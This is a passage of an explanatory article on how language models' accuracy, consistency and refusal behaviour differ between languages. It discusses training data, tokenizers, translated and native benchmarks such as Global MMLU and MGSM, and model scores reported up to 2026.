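# How the accuracy, consistency and safety of language models vary between languages

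## Languages, training data and what can be measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models in a hundred or more languages, mostly through chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, write, translate and program. The quality of the answers depends on the language of the question. A model may answer correctly in English and wrongly in Yoruba, give different accounts of the same event in Chinese and English, or refuse a dangerous request in one language and comply with it in another. Researchers study these differences by asking a model the same or comparable questions in several languages. How far a good result in one language justifies trusting the model in another depends partly on how models learn and partly on what the test compares.

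### How a model learns a language and learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they give it an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and have it repeatedly predict the next piece of text. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that text more probable. The model learns grammar and facts from the text, without anyone entering them by hand, because they help it predict. It therefore gets a lot of practice in a high-resource language, one with much digital text available for training, and little in a low-resource language.

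A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers first train it on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning). The model then writes its own answers, people or other models score them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models learn to refuse in the same way. Some of the examples pair a harmful request, such as one for instructions to build a weapon, with a refusal, and the scoring rewards refusing such requests. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, and developers rely on it carrying over to wordings and languages that were not in the examples.

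English also dominates post-training. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Cohere, reports that instruction-tuning datasets are almost entirely English and that safety work concentrates on English or on one language at a time. Data is easily available for about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Writing good training examples requires fluent speakers with time, electricity and a stable internet connection. Cohere's Aya project recruited volunteers to write training data, but its Burmese group, which started with 35 people, abruptly stopped contributing when civil war broke out. Developers now also generate a lot of training data with existing models, which works best in the languages those models already handle well.

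The examples that teach models to reason step by step are just as unevenly divided between languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most open datasets of this kind are English-only and that the makers of many large models do not disclose the language mix. The project aimed to make a small model reason in the user's language, but its controlled experiments still used about 1.7 million English examples and at most 5,000 translated ones for each other language. The model nevertheless learned to reason in some languages for which it had received no reasoning examples. When an ability learned in one language carries over to another, researchers call it transfer. Without it, models would be close to unusable in most languages.

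### Web text and resource tiers

The usual yardstick for how much text a language has is Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and publishes it; many developers train on filtered versions. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of language proficiency from the company RWS TrainAI, set each language's share of pages in a crawl from early 2026 beside its number of speakers, second-language speakers included. A selection of their figures:

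| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Dzongkha | 0.17 | 0.0001 |

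The first five languages in the table, including French at 4.61%, account for two thirds of all pages. The number of speakers explains little of how the remaining pages are divided among languages. Per speaker, Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages as Tagalog, partly because so much of the Philippine web is in English.

These shares describe a sample of the web, not any company's training data. Common Crawl refers to an "overrepresentation of English-language content" and has been asking speakers of other languages to suggest sites since December 2024. The software that labels the pages recognises only 160 languages, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, and Burkert and colleagues think it undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Counting websites instead of pages also gives English a larger share. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian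 Text NLP*, put English at 40.6% of Common Crawl pages in July 2026 but at 49.6% of websites in a survey by the firm W3Techs in the same month.

A language's share of Common Crawl is a rough measure of its training text, but it predicts translation quality. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight line) with the logarithm of a language's share, so each tenfold increase in share tended to bring a similar gain in quality. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of translating between English and a distant language, which the test cannot separate from a shortage of training text.

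Researchers usually sort languages into resource tiers. The practice goes back to *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which divided languages into six classes. It counted each language's Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for raw text, and its labelled datasets, meaning text to which people have added information such as the correct answer or the grammatical role of each word. Class 5, "the Winners", held seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French, with 2.5 billion speakers. Class 0, "the Left-Behinds", held 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and almost no data of either kind.

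Later studies define the tiers differently, so a tier label means little without its definition. Joshi and colleagues put Korean one class below the top. Burkert and colleagues, who use three tiers, put it in the highest. They place it above Czech, even though Czech has more web pages, because the leading AI companies invest specifically in Korean. Mortazavi and colleagues object to the single label "low-resource" altogether. Persian has a corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, which is ample for pre-training, but little data for post-training, such as people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A model could therefore write good Persian but have had little training in Persian on how to behave.

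### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merges the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, at about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's current models. Frequent English words become single tokens. As *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) points out, tokenizers learn from the same text as the models, so text in a language that is rare in training breaks into more and shorter tokens.

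The English word "name" is normally a single token. Its Gujarati equivalent, નામ, has three characters, each stored as three bytes, so a tokenizer that had learned no Gujarati merges would need nine tokens. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* reports token counts for a Gujarati greeting that begins "હેલો, મારું નામ જીપીટી-4o છે" ("Hello, my name is GPT-4o"). The company's older tokenizer split the full greeting into 145 tokens, and the one it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 splits it into 33. An English version of about 17 words should take a number of tokens in the low twenties.

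When text is split into more tokens, developers pay more to process it, because companies charge by the token. Models also take longer to generate it, because they produce one token at a time, and less of it fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Two studies from 2023 made the problem widely known. In one of them, Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

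Newer tokenizers have narrowed the difference for many languages but have not closed it. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared translations of the same sentences using the tokenizer in OpenAI's current models. Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, and Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, needed 13.7 times as many. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations of 3,001 sentences into 200 written languages (*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, 2026).

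*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compares 19 African languages with English on the same OpenAI tokenizer. The number of tokens per word ranged from 1.35 times the English figure for Hausa to 8.92 times for Bambara in the N'Ko script, with a median of 1.88. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English and 14,000 of Amharic. However, some languages pack into one word what English spreads over three. They need fewer words for the same content, so the per-word ratios overstate how many extra tokens they use.

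Much of the penalty depends on how the tokenizer is designed. Amharic falls from 7.36 times the English figure to 2.47 on the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), 1,012 Somali sentences took 60,010 tokens on GPT-4's older tokenizer and 35,867 on one trained on Somali, even though the Somali tokenizer's vocabulary was less than a sixth the size. But when the size of a vocabulary is fixed, giving more of it to some languages leaves less for others. Arimbur and colleagues, who build tokenizers at a company in Mumbai, retrained theirs with more text from 44 languages on which it trailed OpenAI's. It then overtook OpenAI's on 33 languages but fell behind on 8 where it had been ahead, including Greek, Korean and Polish.

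Somide compared how well the tokenizer splits 15 African languages with GPT-4o's test scores in them and found practically no correlation (0.04). The model averaged 37% on three tests in Wolof, which uses Latin script and splits fairly well, but 59% in Amharic, which splits very badly. Fifteen languages and one ageing model are too few to settle the question, but the result fits the view that the amount of training text matters more for accuracy, while the tokenizer mainly affects the price of using the model.

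### Accuracy, consistency and safety behaviour

Studies of language differences measure at least three separate properties, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy on the same test in another language, in percentage points. A model that scores 85% in English and 70% in Swahili has a gap of 15 points.

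Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not those answers are right. Two invented models and two questions are enough to show that it can part company with accuracy:

| | Capital of Australia? (Canberra) | Capital of Turkey? (Ankara) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, in English | Sydney | Istanbul | 0 of 2 |
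| Model A, in Yoruba | Sydney | Istanbul | 0 of 2 |
| Model B, in English | Canberra | Istanbul | 1 of 2 |
| Model B, in Yoruba | Sydney | Ankara | 1 of 2 |

Consistency between languages and accuracy are separate measures. A model could give the same answer to every question in two languages and always be wrong. Another could score 50% in both languages, an accuracy gap of zero, but never give the same answer to a question in both.

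A model's accuracy in two languages limits the consistency of its answers between them but does not determine it. Suppose each question has one right answer and several wrong ones, and a model scores 80% in both languages. If it misses the same 20% of questions in both and gives the same wrong answers, its consistency is 100%. If it misses entirely different questions in each language, its answers differ on 40% of all questions. Consistency can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 100% even though the accuracy gap is zero. In general, for accuracies *a* and *b*, consistency is at most 1 − |*a* − *b*| and at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative).

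To measure consistency, researchers have to decide whether answers in different languages are equivalent, which is harder for a paragraph of advice than for a date. They often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, but Peppin and colleagues warn that such judges are probably less reliable in low-resource languages. A model can also give different answers when asked the same question twice in the same language. Burkert and colleagues point out that this occasionally happens even with deliberate randomness switched off, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Disagreement between English and Hindi answers is therefore evidence about language only if it exceeds the disagreement between repeated answers in English.

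The third property, safety behaviour, is how a model responds to requests it should refuse. The refusal gap is the difference between its refusal rates for harmful requests in English and in another language. Refusing depends on post-training as well as knowledge, so a model could be as accurate in another language as in English and still have a large refusal gap. A model with a poor command of a language may also misread a harmful request and give an irrelevant answer, so a low refusal rate does not always mean danger. Tests therefore need to count harmful answers as well as missing refusals, especially in low-resource languages.

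### Parallel and native tests

A parallel test asks the same questions in every language, usually through translation. A native test is originally written in the language it examines, and is typically a country's own school-leaving or medical licensing exam. Only parallel tests can strictly measure an accuracy gap or consistency between languages, because both measurements require identical questions. However, a poor translation can make a question harder or change its answer, and the lower score can then be mistaken for a weakness in the model. Translated questions also reflect what mattered where they were written, so a Swahili translation of an American test shows Kenyan users how well the model answers American questions in Swahili.

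Native tests are closer to what people ask in their own language, but their difficulty varies. If a model scores 80% on a Japanese bar exam and 70% on a Brazilian one, the Brazilian exam may be harder.

*M-GATE* includes a test of each type. Its translation task starts from the same English sentences for every language, and Burkert and colleagues use it to compare languages. For its grammar task, linguists wrote sentences in each of 30 languages that test rules peculiar to that language, and the researchers kept the ones that the most models got wrong. A model that scores lower in Finnish than in Thai is therefore not necessarily worse at Finnish. The grammar task did reveal a weakness that translated exams can miss. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of 53 models scored 0.36 at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, and some models that translate competently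 scored close to 0. Because the researchers selected difficult sentences, these scores don't measure how often a model errs on ordinary text, but they do mean that fluent answers in a language are weak evidence that the model has mastered it.

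## Exam questions translated into dozens of languages

Researchers usually measure accuracy gaps between languages by translating an English exam and giving a model every version. They mostly use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, clinical knowledge and US history. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The correct letter stays the same in translation, so a simple program can grade the answers by comparing letters, without a grader who reads the language.

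The questions differ in how much they depend on language. One asks for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q, with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. A model that can do the algebra needs to understand only a few words of the Tamil version. A question about a contract dispute may depend on a single clause, so a translator's mistake or a model's misreading can change the answer.

### Building Global MMLU

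ChatGPT translated MMLU into 26 languages, producing what was once the most widely used multilingual version of the exam. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) set out to replace it with a better version in 42 languages, including English. They first translated the whole exam with Google Translate, which did better than ChatGPT's underlying model in their comparison. Using a separate translator also avoided a possible bias, because language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves and a ChatGPT translation might have raised ChatGPT's own score. People then checked part of the result. For ten languages, the project instead used professional translations that OpenAI had published.

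| Who worked on the translation | Languages |
|---|---|
| Professionals (14) | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Volunteers, for part of the exam (11) | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
| Google Translate only (16) | Chichewa, Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish |

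The volunteers edited an average of 362 questions per language, less than 3% of the exam, and a language needed just 50 human-translated questions to qualify for their group. Most of the Amharic exam is therefore still Google's wording. Across all languages, the reviewers changed 36.9% of the translations they looked at. Many of those edits only improved the fluency, but the high rate suggests that the unreviewed translations also contain many faults.

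Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, object to this mixture of translations by professionals, volunteers and software. They argue that translation quality varies between languages by an unknown amount, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score is due to the model or the translation. The objection matters most for low-resource languages, because most of them are in the bottom row of the table.

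### Questions about American life

Singh and colleagues also asked what the exam is about. Some 200 annotators went through 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people labelling each one. They marked a question as culturally sensitive if half or more of them thought that answering it took knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. This applied to 792 questions, or 28%. (The share in the full exam may differ, because its subjects vary in size and the sample gave them equal weight.)

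Most of that knowledge is Western, and most of the Western knowledge is American. Among questions with a culture label, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% about South Asian culture and 1.1% about African culture. Among those with a region label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The humanities were the main source, with 68% of their questions culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% in science and mathematics. Every sampled question in Moral Scenarios was labelled culturally sensitive, because the model is instructed to judge by American moral standards, even when it takes the exam in a language such as Hausa.

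Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on the culturally sensitive questions alone and on the neutral questions alone, then compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. They counted an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. Part of that difference comes from the sizes of the two sets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking, while a ranking based on the 792 sensitive questions is more affected by chance.

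Question type had little effect on how much scores varied between languages. Scores in low-resource languages had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 6.8 points on sensitive questions and 6.4 on neutral ones, compared with 3.9 and 3.2 in high-resource languages. The amount of text available in a language therefore mattered far more than whether a question was about America.

Because of MMLU's Western slant, an accuracy gap measured with it probably understates the disadvantage of someone who asks in Igbo about life in Nigeria. Models learn American history from a huge amount of English text, and a translated question tests whether they can use that knowledge in another language. A question in Igbo about Nigerian land law would be harder because there is also less text about the subject in any language, and MMLU has very few such questions.

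### A harder exam in 29 languages

By 2025 the best models answered most MMLU questions correctly, and Xuan and colleagues built a test from a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Its questions require more reasoning than MMLU's, and each has ten options, so guessing scores 10% on average. Four specialists first corrected the English originals, which contained duplicates, run-on words and options that did not fit their questions. The researchers then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to translate 11,829 questions into 28 languages and to critique and revise the translations. They used OpenAI models to find remaining discrepancies, and the serious ones were referred to people.

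Finally, two professional translators for each of 15 languages rated a sample of 280 questions. They judged only the Yoruba law questions bad enough to redo. On a five-point accuracy scale, they gave Korean 4.90, Chinese 4.70, Wolof 4.14 and Yoruba 4.06. Different people rated each language and may have differed in strictness, but the scores suggest that even a careful process produces somewhat worse exams in low-resource languages.

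The paper reports gaps of up to 24.3 points. Some of its individual results are worse than that, as this selection shows (accuracy in %):

| Model | English | Hindi | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 79.8 | 74.5 | 65.9 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 79.6 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 63.4 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 71.5 | 47.8 | 24.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 71.8 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 46.4 |
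| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 74.9 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 73.5 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 80.7 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 70.8 |

Phi-4 had a gap of 36 points in Swahili and 47 in Telugu. It scored almost the same as Qwen3-32B in English but answered less than half as many Telugu questions correctly.

Two of the Qwen models appear twice because they can answer with or without first writing out a long reasoning trace. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 3 points in English but by 19 in Telugu, which cut the gap between the two languages from 21 points to under 5. With reasoning, the model could evidently work out much of what it had seemed not to know in Telugu.

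A few of the results cannot be measurements of knowledge. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 2.2% in Swahili and 1.5% in Nepali, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program could recognise. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.4% in Vietnamese, and the format of its answers is again a likelier explanation than greater knowledge in Vietnamese. A very low score in a language can therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions in it, which is still a real problem for users, rather than a lack of knowledge.

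### Do larger models have smaller gaps?

Developers have improved their models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether size alone closes the gap to English, using translations of twelve English tests in 61 languages. They concluded that the gap does not consistently narrow as models grow. The table shows a more specific pattern in one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each cell gives the English score and, after the slash, the average gap to English. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

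| Parameters (billions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.1 / 4.9 | 50.0 / 20.5 | 61.0 / 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 34.9 / 7.7 | 65.6 / 34.0 | 76.1 / 30.0 |
| 7 | 39.3 / 9.6 | 76.4 / 36.9 | 85.4 / 18.1 |
| 14 | 41.3 / 9.7 | 80.7 / 35.1 | 86.1 / 11.8 |
| 32 | 41.8 / 8.5 | 81.5 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 7.6 |
| 72 | 43.8 / 7.6 | 83.8 / 28.8 | 90.0 / 5.5 |

On all three tests, the gap between English and other languages first grows with model size and then shrinks. The smallest model has a small gap because its scores are close to guessing in most languages and, on MMLU, not far above it in English. Somewhat larger models improve first in English, which widens the gap. Once English scores have little room left to rise, scores in the other languages catch up. Han and colleagues likewise observe that the gap begins to close only when a model nears its limit in English. A small gap therefore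 indicates good performance across languages only if the scores are high.

These were pre-trained models without post-training, and most of the tests scored them in an unusual way. The researchers checked which answer option the model rated most probable as a continuation of the text, instead of asking it for a letter. This method gives very low MMLU scores. The best open model averaged 36%, while GPT-4o, which they questioned in the normal way, averaged 70%. Xuan and colleagues tested models that users can talk to, and the larger Qwen3 model had the smaller gap in Swahili: 17 points against 25 without reasoning, and 10 against 18 with it. Size seems to help once a model scores well above chance, but neither study can separate its effect from that of other differences between the models, such as their training data.

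### Scores of models from 2026

The most recent scores come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model's abilities and safety. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, Anthropic published Global MMLU scores for several of its own models and for two competitors, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which it tested itself. A selection (accuracy in %):

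| | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.6 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 91.4 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 87.4 | 79.2 | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| Nepali | 90.9 | 87.3 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 83.4 | 91.3 | 89.2 |
| Kyrgyz | 88.9 | 81.4 | 88.1 | 89.7 |
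| Yoruba | 84.4 | 76.9 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| Igbo | 82.9 | 71.9 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| All 42 languages | 90.4 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 90.6 |

The gap has shrunk to between 1 and 2 points for Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in the 29 languages of the upper two tiers, which include most of the languages in which people use chatbots. In the low-resource tier, the same three models still have average gaps of 4 to 6 points.

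Scores within that tier vary widely. Opus 4.8 does nearly as well in Nepali as in the tier that includes Hindi, but in Igbo it scores 10 points lower than in English. That gap is smaller than those of 2025, but it means the model gets more than twice as many questions wrong in Igbo (17%) as in English (7%). The comparison with 2025 is only rough, because MMLU-ProX is a harder exam with more room for differences to appear.

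The weakest language differs from model to model. Opus 4.8 does worst in Igbo, GPT-5.4 in Yoruba and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Kyrgyz, where it scores below the other two despite leading them in English. All three answered the same exam, so these differences must come mainly from the models. Users therefore can't judge how well one company's model will handle a language from how well another's does.

Cheaper models lag much further behind in low-resource languages than in English. Sonnet 4.6 scores 1 point below Opus 4.8 in English, 8 points below it in the low-resource tier and 11 points below it in Igbo. Companies that build chatbots often pick a cheaper model, and testing it in English would show them little of this gap.

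By September 2026 the averages had risen again. Anthropic reported 94.0% over the 42 languages for Claude Fable 5.1, more than Opus 4.8 had scored in English alone four months earlier. Claude Opus 5 averaged 92.5% and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0%. The September card gives only an average for each of these models, from a single run of the exam, whereas the May card listed every low-resource language separately.

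An average over 42 languages conceals a lot. Suppose a model scored 95.5% in 38 languages and 79.75% in the other four:

(38 × 95.5 + 4 × 79.75) / 42 = 94.0

This invented model has the same average as one that scores 94.0% in every language, but in four languages it gets about one answer in five wrong. If a model's accuracy in Igbo alone fell by 10 points, its average would fall by only 0.24 points, less than the 0.4 points by which Fable 5.1 improved on its predecessor, Fable 5. The average alone is therefore not enough to show whether Fable 5.1 is good in Igbo, though it may well be, since its average leaves less room for weak languages than Opus 4.8's did.

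The average also gives each of the 42 languages equal weight, however many people speak it, and leaves out all others. A language can enter a test like Global MMLU only if translation software exists for it, which excludes most of the world's languages. Even the languages in the low-resource tier, such as Swahili and Hausa, have comparatively large amounts of text. It would be premature to conclude from this evidence that a model's gap has closed for the many languages with almost no digital text.

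### Exams from the countries themselves

Tests written originally in each language avoid both translation and American subject matter. INCLUDE has about 22,600 questions in 44 languages, drawn from regional school, university and professional exams. MILU, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, covers ten Indian languages and English, with questions that require knowledge of local culture.

In the May card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored 87.6% on INCLUDE and 90.3% on MILU, compared with 90.4% on Global MMLU, the translated exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored a little lower on INCLUDE (90.7%) than on Global MMLU (92.2%). The scores may be lower because models know less about local matters than about American ones, but it could equally be because the questions are harder or the set of languages is different.

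The native exams show that strong results in other languages don't depend on translated American questions. A model that gets around 90% of questions right on exams people wrote in their own languages can evidently read those languages and knows a lot about the places where they are spoken. On MILU, Gemini's average gap to English was 1.9 points, close to its 2.1 points on Global MMLU. In September, Anthropic reported 93.0% on MILU for Fable 5.1, a point below the model's average on the translated exam.

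This reassurance does not cover the languages with the largest gaps. MILU covers only India, and INCLUDE has no language from sub-Saharan Africa. The system cards' scores for Igbo, Yoruba, Chichewa and Shona therefore come entirely from translated questions, and people checked only the Yoruba translations.

### Whether translation errors enlarge or hide the gap

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap in a low-resource language could come from bad translations.

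Suppose a share *e* of the translated questions is so garbled that a model can only guess, and that it does as well on the rest as in English, where its accuracy is *a*. Its score in the other language is then (1 − *e*)*a* + 0.25*e*, and the gap is *e*(*a* − 0.25). For garbled questions to explain all of Opus 4.8's 10-point gap in Igbo, they would have to make up 14.7% of the exam. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap on the same exam was only 5 points, so at most 7.2% of the questions can be garbled, which would lower Opus 4.8's score by 4.9 points. Translation errors could therefore account for at most about half of Opus 4.8's gap, and the rest reflects the model's weakness in Igbo.

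The estimate assumes that garbled questions lower every model's score equally. Some models may be better than others at working out what a garbled question meant, which would weaken the bound. However, the Yoruba scores support the same conclusion. Professionals translated that exam, and there were still gaps of 8.5 points for Opus 4.8 and 9.5 for GPT-5.4.

Other features of these tests make the gap look smaller than it is. Machine translations tend to stay close to the English phrasing, which may suit a model trained mostly on English better than a native speaker's wording would. MMLU's questions and answers have also been public since 2020, so a model trained on them might match a translated question to the original and reproduce the answer.

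Scores also depend on which responses and questions are left out. In the May card, Anthropic left out the small fraction of responses that its software could not read. If a model produces more of these in Igbo than in English, leaving them out inflates its Igbo score. Han and colleagues removed a question from all 61 languages if their checks flagged it as culturally sensitive in any one of them. This makes the comparison fairer but also removes questions on which scores are especially likely to differ between languages.

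Checks on translation quality are weakest in the languages where errors are most likely. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their tests, translate the results back into English and grade how well the meaning was preserved. They then had people rate 100 of its MMLU translations per language alongside OpenAI's professional ones and found them about equally good, except in Chinese, where GPT-4o's were less faithful. But that comparison covered languages such as Spanish, German, Korean and Arabic, so it is little evidence of how well GPT-4o translates into Burmese or Khmer, which are also in the test.

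The multiple-choice format is perhaps the main reason these exams can hide a model's weaknesses in a language. Picking one of four options takes less command of a language than writing a paragraph in it, and a few familiar technical terms may be enough to identify the right one. Anthropic acknowledges that its three multilingual tests may not capture fluency, grammar or cultural awareness. In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o's average gap was 2.3 points on MMLU but 10.8 on HellaSwag and 11.2 on MultiNLI, which depend less on specialist knowledge and more on understanding ordinary sentences. Translation may explain some of that difference, since a small change of wording can spoil such questions, but it is unlikely to explain a roughly fivefold difference by itself.

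Tests that make the model write, such as Burkert and colleagues' translations into another language and back, reveal weaknesses that exam scores can miss. These translation tests can miss weaknesses too, because a model may recover the meaning of its own clumsy translation when a native speaker could not. A user who wants a letter or leaflet in Igbo therefore learns little from a model's Igbo exam score, and would do better to have an Igbo speaker read a sample of its writing.

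## Mathematics problems and the language a model reasons in

Mathematics problems avoid most of the cultural slant of translated exams, because their answers are the same in every language and solving them takes no knowledge of a particular country's law or history. The model also has to produce the number itself, so it can't pick out the right option by recognising a familiar term. It usually writes out its working first, in what is called a reasoning trace. The trace is often in English even when the question is in Thai or Swahili, so researchers also study the language of the trace.

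### A school test that the best models have outgrown

The standard test is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), which Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. Professional translators, who had promised in writing not to use translation software, put 250 English word problems into ten languages. Each problem takes two to eight steps. The researchers showed the models worked examples first, including this one:

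| English | German |
|---|---|
| Roger has 5 tennis balls. | Roger hat 5 Tennisbälle. |
| He buys 2 more cans of tennis balls. | Er kauft noch 2 Dosen Tennisbälle. |
| Each can has 3 tennis balls. | In jeder Dose sind 3 Tennisbälle. |
| How many tennis balls does he have now? | Wie viele Tennisbälle hat er jetzt? |

In both languages the working is 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. The researchers had two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, write the working in the language of the question or in English. In a third condition, Google Translate first put the question itself into English. Accuracy in %:

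| | English | German | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, working in the question's language | 53.6 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3, working in English | 53.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3, question translated first | 53.6 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 42.8 |
| PaLM, working in the question's language | 62.4 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 45.6 |
| PaLM, working in English | 62.4 | 53.6 | 44.4 | 46.8 |
| PaLM, question translated first | 62.4 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 49.6 |

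GPT-3 solved almost none of the problems in Telugu but 43% of the same problems translated into English, so the difficulty was the language rather than the arithmetic. PaLM did far better in Telugu, although Telugu made up only 0.02% of its training text.

By 2025 the best models solved nearly every problem in English but still seemed to struggle in some other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which was surprising for a high-resource language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traced most such gaps to the test. A widely used scoring program read "2.000", which can mean two thousand in French text, as 2. It also failed on Bengali numerals, which was the main reason Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali.

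Some translations were wrong as well. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and "every second glass" costs 60% of that, so four glasses cost 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = $16. The German version gave the discount on each additional glass, which makes the total 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = $14, so a model that read the German correctly would be marked wrong.

With better scoring and corrected questions, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best and worst of the eleven languages were at most 2 percentage points (five problems) apart. However, Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong, and had Gemini retranslate them until models could solve them. This procedure fixes real errors, but it may also replace correct sentences that the models had misread. Weaker models can still score much lower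 in some languages on the corrected test. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

Models may also have seen the problems in training, because the English originals have been public since 2021. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 such problems into templates in 15 languages, from which a program can generate new versions with different names and numbers. The open models in the study scored 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the originals. The drop varied by language but was no larger in low-resource ones, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of the gap between languages.

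### Southeast Asian languages in 2026

In *DEEPSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) extended MGSM to languages that most tests leave out. For 12 Southeast Asian languages, professional translators produced any missing versions of MGSM and four other tests. The researchers class Vietnamese, Filipino, Indonesian and Thai as high-resource, and Malay, Cebuano, Javanese, Sundanese, Burmese, Ilocano, Khmer and Lao as low-resource. They told the models to reason in the language of each problem. The table compares the mathematics scores with those on a reading test, in which the model must copy the answer to a question from a passage.

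| | Maths, English | Maths, high-resource | Maths, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
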